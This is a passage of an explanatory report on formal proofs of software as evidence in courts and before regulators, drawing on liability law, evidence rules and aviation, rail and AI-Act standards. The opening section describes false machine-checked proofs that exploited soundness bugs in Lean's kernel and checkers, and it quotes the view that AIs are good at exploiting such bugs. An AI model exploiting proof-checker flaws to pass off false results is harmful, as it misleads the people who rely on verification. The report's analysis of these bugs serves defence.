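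On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, and that Lean listed no axioms behind it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the apparent disproof to a missing check in Lean's kernel. Brossard used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1.

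Brossard concludes that checking the proof independently was not sufficient against this flaw. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notice with which Lean's developers released the repair on 28 July, gives the more reassuring explanation that nanoda did not share the kernel's bug. Kumar's proof exploited that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the copy of nanoda was a week old, and nanoda's developer had already repaired the newer version.

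This was one of several such bugs in 2026. Six days earlier, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had repaired another, which Patrick Hulin found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released in August, lists five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five also affected comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that may be meant to deceive. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny false proof of the theorem, whose real formal proof, by the AI model Claude, is vast. The fault was in a text-handling function outside the kernel, and the developers have patched it. Leonardo de Moura expects more cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

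Many people are now writing alternative checkers. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* compares them on a public set of invalid proofs. In late November 2026, nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, while the official kernel and nanoda rejected them all. These results are good evidence about known tricks, but weaker evidence about new ones.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger these bugs. Lean's developers attribute the July attacks to malicious code that runs while Lean builds the proof, and Monniaux and Boulmé consider accidental exploitation highly unlikely for Coq, which has had about one critical bug a year. In a lawsuit, however, the proof comes from someone with an interest in the result. The opposing expert should recheck it with the current kernel and at least one up-to-date independent checker, on a computer that the other party does not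 control. Old proofs should be rechecked in the same way, and a valid one should pass.

### The falling cost of proof

The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, some of it on tools and methods they could reuse. That is roughly half a working day per line, and few agencies would have paid for that much work on eligibility software.

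AI systems now do much of the work of writing proofs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how their company verifies cryptographic code already in commercial use. Tools translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and libraries supply the mathematical specifications. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs, which Lean then checks. Because the proofs are about the Lean translation, relying on them also requires trusting the translation tools.

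Mathematics has changed just as quickly. In an account on skybrian-links, a mathematician recalls that in 2025 a formal version of global class field theory, a large area of number theory, "seemed like a fantasy". In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

An AI prover's failed attempts do no harm, because the kernel rejects them. But the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people have to check the specification. Good organisation can keep that task small. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 2026 release that names each main result, the file containing it and the axioms it uses, so a reviewer has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. At the time, only AI agents had reviewed it.

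For a benefits system, the statements to review would be rules like the one about federal findings, and the reviewer would need to know both the law and the logic. The lawyer and programmer who worked together on French housing benefits spent their time on this sort of task, which a faster prover would not have done for them. Letting one AI system write both the specification and the program is also risky, since it may misread the statute the same way in both. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than the specification's author write the tests for it.

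### What to disclose with a formal finding

*Granite* (2026), which verifies processor designs against a contract about what information they may leak, is a good model for disclosure. It lists what a reader has to trust, including a contract of about 700 lines, a model of the memory, the Rocq kernel and the program that prints the circuit design. It also names the parts that the reader need not trust because the proof covers them. A party that relies on a formal finding should provide a similar list, which for the repaired income test might look like this:

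| Item | What to disclose | Repaired income test |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The formula, its meaning in plain words and the legal text behind it | The program approves everyone with a federal finding and earnings of at most $6,585 |
| Version | Hashes of the source code, compiled program, model and settings, and evidence that they match the running system | The three lines as repaired, with the limit set at $3,260 |
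| Assumptions | The range of inputs, all axioms, and what must be true of the data, network and hardware | Earnings are whole dollars from 0 to 20,000, and `finding` matches the federal record |
| Tools | Name and version of each translator, solver and compiler, and whether they rejected a deliberately false statement | The symbolic execution tool, the SMT solver and the compiler |
| Certificate | The file, the checker and instructions for running it, or a statement that there is none | A short contradiction for each path that ends in refusal |
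| Not examined | Parts of the system and legal duties outside the proof | Wrongful approvals, age, savings, other income, the database and the decision letter |

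## What courts need

A formal finding helps a party in court only if that party's expert can get the program and the logs, the judge admits the result as evidence, and the judge or jury believes it. No court appears to have relied on a formal proof about an automated decision system. A lawyer who wanted to use one would have to argue from cases about other evidence, such as breath tests and expert reviews of car software.

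### Getting the code and the logs

In the discovery stage of a US federal civil case, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A company that wants to keep its code secret can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the code and how. Trade secrecy gives no blanket exemption, so the two sides usually argue about the conditions of access. A typical order requires the code to be kept on a computer with no network connection, where the other side's experts may read it but print only a few pages.

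Such an order can rule out formal verification by accident, because an expert who may only read code on a screen can't run a solver on it. The expert's side should ask permission to install the tools on that computer, compile the program there and take the results away. A counterexample reveals fairly little, since it consists of inputs and a decision, but a proof certificate can reveal much of the program's logic, so the order should also name the people who may check it. A company might offer a zero-knowledge proof instead, but the expert couldn't use it to look for faults nobody has thought of yet.

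Access to the formula behind a decision can change what a case is about. When Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, it refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants obtained the formula through a federal lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented them, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records behind the formula because of errors in the data. In 2016 the court held that the budget system violated due process, so a proof that the software followed the formula would not have helped Idaho.

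Criminal courts have differed on whether to require disclosure of software used against a defendant. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the weighting secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access, under a protective order, to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that links mixed DNA samples to suspects. Access to source code is better suited to a dispute about what a program did because it helps experts find bugs, which a warning does not.

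### A phone contract in Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the European Union who are subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they can demand without suing for damages. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk.

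The court held that the company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

That is a counterfactual answer, the kind soid derives from a program's code. The customer could learn from a solver, for example, that every income above a certain figure would have led to approval if nothing else changed. Because of the words "actually applied", a plausible explanation of another version of the program would not satisfy the court's test, so the company needs a record of which version it ran.

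Dun & Bradstreet could not simply invoke trade secrecy either. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access in each case. Austrian law had generally denied access that would endanger a trade secret, and the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit such a general rule. An authority could therefore have its own expert query the secret code and pass on only the answers, without the customer gaining a right to the code itself.

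### Defective software and who has to prove it

For physical harm, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product, whether built into a car or supplied online. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

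A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order for relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case a carmaker could not comply by handing over unexplained logs.

The directive also relieves the claimant of some of the burden of proof:

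| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

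The defendant can rebut each presumption. Suppose a car with a large neural network hits a pedestrian, and the claimant's expert shows that a defect is likely but cannot fully analyse the network. If the court presumes a defect, the carmaker has to show that there was none. If its verifier runs out of time, the uncertainty counts against the carmaker. This gives manufacturers a reason to build systems they can verify.

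Marie Noon's refusal would fall outside these rules even if it had happened in Europe. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The cost of medicines after a wrongful refusal and the cost of a refused loan are both financial losses. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

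A claimant sues under the national law that implements the directive, and the deadline for passing those laws is also 9 December 2026. The laws can differ between countries. For example, a country may remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The lawyer therefore has to check the national law and its starting date before relying on any row of the table.

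### A solver's result under Rule 702

Once an expert has a result, a US federal court decides whether to admit it under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the methods are reliable;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of the methods to the case.

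In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a method is reliable, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts. The factors are guidance, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. An expert who had used a solver on the toy income test could address them like this:

| Factor | What the expert can offer |
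|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | The other side can rerun the query, and can feed the tool a false statement to see whether the tool rejects it |
| Peer review | A large published literature on solvers and symbolic execution, but nobody has reviewed this particular formula |
| Error rate | Known bugs, competition results and an independently checked certificate |
| Standards for using it | A standard format for formulas, but none for translating a statute |
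| General acceptance | Wide use by computer scientists and chip designers, but no settled practice in court |

The error rate is the most awkward of these. An expert who answers "zero" because a valid proof has no exceptions could be cross-examined about the machine-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. A percentage would not mean much either, because a solver's failures depend on the type of formula and not on chance. The expert would do better to name the tool's known bugs, explain why they do not affect the formula at issue, and show that a second program accepted the certificate. Translation errors are easier to count, and Jurayj and colleagues have counted them for tax cases.

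A judge is more likely to exclude a formal finding for its facts than for its logic. Suppose the state offers a proof about the repaired income test, but it refused the applicant before the repair. The method is sound and the proof is valid, but the result does not bear on the applicant's case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Missing evidence about which version ran leaves such a gap.

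A specification interprets the law, and federal judges generally do not let experts testify about what the law means. The expert should therefore present the specification as an assumption. For example, if the statute requires approval at earnings of up to $6,585, the program violated it by denying approval at $4,000. The lawyers can then argue about whether the statute requires this, and the judge decides.

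### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering machine output without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition presented by someone who merely pressed the button. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a computer record is authentic, but Furman stresses that an authentic output can still be unreliable. The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert.

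The committee published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the draft addressed speculative future needs. Most commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

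In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It revised the text, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that it scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule therefore remains a draft. Before the conference, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

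The revised draft is still useful as a guide to what judges might ask. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note suggests that courts consider:

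- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works.

A controller that kept a replayable log and committed to its program would have good answers to the third point and part of the fifth, but a proof alone would not satisfy the first two.

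Under the note, a court should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, but the party offering it may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low. So the draft would not require a formal proof where tests are good enough. That is sensible for a neural network too large to verify, provided the tests included people like the one in the case.

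It is unclear whether the draft would cover a solver. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", and a solver that reports a formula as unsatisfiable only loosely fits this definition. Law professor Andrea Roth had suggested the words "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, which would certainly include a solver's result. The question may seldom arise in practice, because a party with a formal proof needs an expert to explain it, and Rule 702 then applies.

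Furman also writes that an AI process cannot be cross-examined. This is less true of a program that soid can handle, since the opposing expert can run new queries on it. The concern still applies to a large network. The draft note suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### England's presumption that computers work

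Under the common law, English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Once the challenger points to such evidence, the other side has to prove that the system was reliable.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that the section did not address the main causes of computer error, and Parliament repealed it in 1999.

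In the same year, the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls in many branches' accounts, and over the next 16 years courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of theft, fraud or false accounting. Defendants needed evidence of software faults to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

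One of the bugs affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. The subpostmaster entered a transfer of £8,000, the screen appeared to freeze, and pressing the key again made Horizon record the transfer four times, which left a false shortfall of £24,000. A verifier could have tested whether Horizon recorded each transfer exactly once, and a defendant would have needed a counterexample to that property to rebut the presumption. A proof of another property, such as correct addition, would have made Horizon look reliable without revealing the fault.

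The government ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her more flexible second version, in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

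She withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also cited a letter in which she described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill received royal assent on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

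The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the subject two days later. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly. The members approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft changes were to Part 20, on hearsay, and the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, did not amend that part.

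The presumption therefore still applies. Lord Arbuthnot acknowledged this when he said that the minister's plan "leaves in place the absurdity". Procedural rules could make parties disclose more about a system, but they are unlikely to abolish a rule of evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee agreed its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible.

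The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost every trial now involves phone records or other computer output. But it is a better argument against section 69 than against the March amendment, which would have required evidence of reliability only when someone had a reasonable challenge. Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem of how a person harmed by a glitch can make a case without proper access to the system, which neither version fully solves.

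Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 helps with one type of error. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. In the toy income test, this rule would cover the caseworker's blank box but not a mistake in the three lines of code.

### How much a proof can persuade

Suppose a court admits the state's proof that the repaired income test never refuses an eligible applicant with a federal finding. The conclusion is certain if three assumptions hold. Give them invented probabilities:

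| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system's data on the applicant were accurate | 0.95 |
| The program that ran was the one in the proof | 0.90 |
| The solver's formula matched the compiled program | 0.90 |

If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77. That meets the civil standard of the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), but not the criminal standard, because a chance of nearly one in four that at least one assumption fails leaves a reasonable doubt.

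The 0.77 is a minimum, since the program might have treated the applicant correctly even if an assumption failed. If there were an even chance of that, the probability of correct treatment would be 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.88. Even if the failures were not independent, the chance that all three assumptions hold would still be between 0.75 and 0.90. It would be 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.75 if no two assumptions ever failed together, and 0.90 if the failures overlapped as much as possible, perhaps because one faulty update caused them all.

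The calculation can help a party decide what to work on. A better solver would not affect the second assumption, but printing a hash of the program on the decision letter might raise that assumption's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 and the product to 0.85.

Courts do not simply multiply probabilities together, partly because the numbers usually have no source. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied guesses about a couple who had committed a robbery, such as one in ten for a man with a beard and one in four for a man with a moustache. He concluded that a random couple had a one in 12 million chance of matching. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because nobody had shown that the figures were right or that the features were independent, and men with beards often have moustaches. English judges are also wary. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), the Court of Appeal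 rejected deciding the cause of a fire by assigning percentages to the possible causes.

Courts also treat a proved fact as settled. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B* (2008) that the law uses only two values, zero and one, so a fact that is more likely than not counts as having happened. This can lead a court to accept a weakly supported conclusion. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.7, a judge who considers them one at a time could accept all three and then the conclusion, although the chance that all three hold is only 0.34.

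Some evidence scholars, notably Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, reply that judges and juries compare whole explanations and choose the more plausible one. The other side's story also has several parts, each of which could be false. Their account is probably closer to what happens in a courtroom, but it doesn't protect a party whose lawyer attacks the assumptions one at a time. An opponent of a formal finding should ask the court to consider the assumptions together.

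### Two examinations of Toyota's code

Two groups of experts examined the same car software and left very different impressions. After many reports of Toyotas accelerating without warning, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. Its engineers studied the 2005 Camry's electronic throttle software, which had more than 280,000 lines of code. Their methods included model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach.

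Their 2011 report found no electronic fault that explained the dangerous accelerations. It also warned that this did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of analysis could prove software this complex free of errors. Much of the public discussion left out the warning.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, about a 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger. The claimants' expert, Michael Barr, had studied the source code under strict security. He testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, along with several of the safeguards meant to catch such a failure. He also said that the main processor's memory could not detect and correct corrupted bits, although NASA had understood that it could.

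An assumption about hardware had therefore led NASA to discount a failure that Barr considered likely. Even a correct proof about the code would have depended on an assumption about hardware. The failure Barr described would leave no record, so he could not show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, and he gave his opinion as more likely than not. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict shows that a civil claimant can win with evidence of a plausible fault and no log. It does not establish that the software failed, because jurors do not give reasons and these jurors had also heard about skid marks and Toyota's development practices.

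### Breath tests and the defence's own search

New Jersey's courts examined code more closely in *State v. Chun* (2008), a challenge to the Alcotest, a device that measures alcohol in drivers' breath. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted disclosing the source code, but both sides eventually had outside firms review it. The review found that when an officer took a third breath sample, a buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory) could make the device report a wrong result.

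The state's Supreme Court held that the Alcotest was reliable on certain conditions, ordered a correction to the software, and specified how to recalculate the affected results. This is a good model for handling a counterexample. The bug affected a definable group of tests, so the court could deal with those and keep the rest.

The code review could not cover how the police maintained the devices, and even a correct program could not compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court ruled out results from machines that had been calibrated without a required temperature check, which affected more than 20,000 tests.

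Draeger's code was short enough to read, and its output could be compared with a clear right answer. Programs that interpret DNA mixtures or gunshot recordings are harder to judge because their output is a statistical estimate. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the defence search for failures in cases like the defendant's instead of accepting the developer's average accuracy. A DNA program might do well on most laboratory samples but badly on mixtures from four people, one of whom contributed very little DNA. If the defendant's case involves such a mixture, the program's average accuracy is little evidence that its result is correct.

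The defence would define a range of inputs similar to the evidence and look for the worst error in that range. A formal verifier does much the same with a range of inputs around one case, but it needs a formula for the correct answer. For DNA, the correct answer comes from laboratory samples with known contributors, so testers can find errors but cannot prove that there are none.

For this kind of testing, the defence needs a copy of the software that it can run as often as it likes, and an expert to run it. Abebe and colleagues recognise that many defence lawyers have neither. Protective orders can provide the copy, as in *Pickett*, but a defendant who relies on a public defender may still have no expert to test it.

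## What regulators need

A regulator can demand evidence before a system makes its first decision, while a fault is still easy to fix. It can't demand the most thorough evidence about every program, so it normally asks for more where a failure would do more harm. Some safety regulators that work this way already accept formal proofs, and their rules specify what must accompany a proof.

### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

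DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, assigns each program a level according to the worst effect of a failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Minor injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Inconvenience | 26 |
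| E | None | 0 |

*AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), accepts the software standard DO-178C as one way to show compliance with airworthiness rules. One of the standard's objectives is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The manufacturer submits a plan, an index of the exact software version, and a summary of how it met the objectives. It must produce the underlying tests, reviews and proofs on request.

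DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets a proof replace some of the tests. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the conditions that the supplement's drafting group proposed. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption, such as the range of values from a sensor. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the property holds for the compiled program. Brown and colleagues expected testing of the compiled program to remain mandatory.

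Testers normally also measure which parts of the code their tests have executed, because an unexecuted part may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. This measure means nothing for a proof, which executes no code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain the four activities that DO-333 substitutes for it. Applied to the original toy income test and its specification, they would find three faults:

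| Activity | Result for the toy income test |
|---|---|
| Prove each requirement in full and justify the assumptions | Fails, with earnings of $4,000 as a counterexample |
| Check that the requirements give an output for every input | Fails, because the specification never says when to refuse |
| Look for dependencies that the design does not mention | Fails, because the result depends on `flag` and the design calls for `finding` |
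| Look for code that no requirement calls for | Finds nothing in three lines |

The second activity is the most useful for decision systems. An aviation reviewer would have sent back the repaired program's specification because it covered only wrongful refusals. However, the check cannot reveal a missing requirement about something nobody listed as an input, such as savings.

Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes what each function must do as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Airbus still tests timing, hardware and how the functions work together. According to Moy and Ledinot, the proofs took less effort overall than the tests they replaced, largely because they made maintenance easier. Their co-authors include an Airbus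 engineer, and Moy's employer sells verification tools, so the assessment is not independent.

Dassault Aviation experimented with using proofs to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal conditions in its flight control software, a job it had previously done by hand. Range calculations like those used for neural networks proved about 85% of the conditions, and other provers handled the rest. The company could not compare the cost with that of testing because it had never tested these conditions.

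If a proof replaces a test, the authority also has to trust the tool that produced the proof. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool and demands more where an error in the tool could do more damage. Formal tools have rarely gone through this process, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, so the agency paid for trial runs, including a simulated qualification of the Kind 2 model checker. Proof certificates might reduce the work, because a manufacturer could then qualify the small checker instead of the large tool that searches for the proof. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system and matches the results to the objectives in DO-178C, to show authorities what a file could look like.

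Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, arguably do not change that. The flight control software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that the code met them would have been valid, but the requirements allowed the software to push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor.

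### Trains and secure devices

European railway standards grade software on four safety integrity levels. The 2011 standard, EN 50128, recommends formal proof at the lower two levels and highly recommends it at the upper two, which include the signalling functions that keep trains apart. A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify its alternative in writing, and an independent assessor reviews the choice. Proof is not compulsory, because a supplier can use an accepted combination of other techniques. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps the four levels.

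The best-known railway proof concerns the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998. Engineers used the B method, in which they start from an abstract statement of what the software must do, refine it in steps until it is code, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. This produced about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code and nearly 28,000 statements to prove. The engineers did not unit-test that code, and later testing of the whole system found no bugs in it. For railway systems, such proofs go into the verification report, which supports the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

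The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, has seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy. Level 7 adds a formal specification, a formal high-level design, and a proof that the two correspond. An accredited laboratory examines these documents and the product, and a national body issues the certificate.

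Two features of these certificates can mislead a buyer. Even level 7, the highest, does not require a proof about the code, so the proof of the seL4 kernel goes further than any certificate requires. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product's claims, and the developer largely chooses those claims. One product certified at level 7 is a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. That claim is far simpler than "this system refuses no eligible applicant".

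### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no special rules for formal proofs. It imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that score people's credit or assess their eligibility for public benefits. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, so the toy income test and Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the Act, even though a solver can easily check both.

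The high-risk rules have not yet started to apply. Under a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit and benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which Annex I covers, the date is 2 August 2028. The main duties, and what a proof could contribute to each, are these:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a proof could contribute |
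|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance | It can rule out a risk on the list, but cannot find a missing one |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Describe the design, assumptions, versions and tests before sale | It belongs beside the test reports |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically | It can show that the program writes an entry for every decision |
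| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | Very little, because accuracy depends on real cases |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Withstand errors and faults | It can cover every disturbance in a stated range, for smaller networks |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Show that the system meets the requirements | It supports the case but does not settle it |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Counterfactual queries can help to find the cause |
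| Explanation (Article 86) | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | A solver can derive which facts would have changed the output |

Annex IV requires much of what an expert needs to judge a proof. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must describe the system's logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and keep the file for ten years. But the annex does not require a formal specification, so a provider can comply with a prose description that no solver could check.

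Providers and the organisations that use their systems have to keep logs for a much shorter period, with a minimum of six months. That would have been long enough for Marie Noon's appeal in Michigan, which took four months, but a lawsuit might begin after the controller had deleted the logs. A published hash would still show that a log had existed, but not what was in it.

For credit and benefits systems, the provider does its own conformity assessment. It checks its own file, signs a declaration and registers the system. No outside body examines a proof before launch, whereas a laboratory does under the Common Criteria. Authorities can inspect the file later, and can obtain the source code if documents and tests are insufficient. A proof certificate would be valuable at that stage because the authority could check it rather than just read it.

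Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone may have died because of it. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a provider could have to report a discriminatory credit model. Before informing the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In tests by Judson and colleagues, the slowest soid query about a simulated car took less than five minutes. The deadline therefore leaves time for such an investigation if the model is small and the log is complete.

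The AI Act's right to an explanation is wider in one respect than the data protection right that Dun & Bradstreet had to honour, which covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act's right also applies when an official makes the final decision based on a system's output. A solver's answer would explain the output, but the official would still have to explain how much weight they gave it.

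### Standards that are still missing

Providers that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

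Only one standard for high-risk systems is in place. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. A provider with excellent procedures can still sell a model that wrongly refuses people. Nothing yet gives a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness.

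An international standard on formal methods for neural networks does exist. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply them at each stage of a network's life. It covers four kinds of property:

- stability, meaning that the decision stays the same throughout a range of inputs;
- sensitivity, or how much the output varies over that range;
- relevance, or which inputs influence the output;
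- reachability, or which states a system can get into when the network controls it.

The proof that a lender's decision would stay the same despite a $10,000 error in income or debt is a stability result. A provider could cite the standard to show that it used a recognised method, but would still have to justify the $10,000 figure, because the standard does not specify how large an error a lender should allow for. Following the standard also does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

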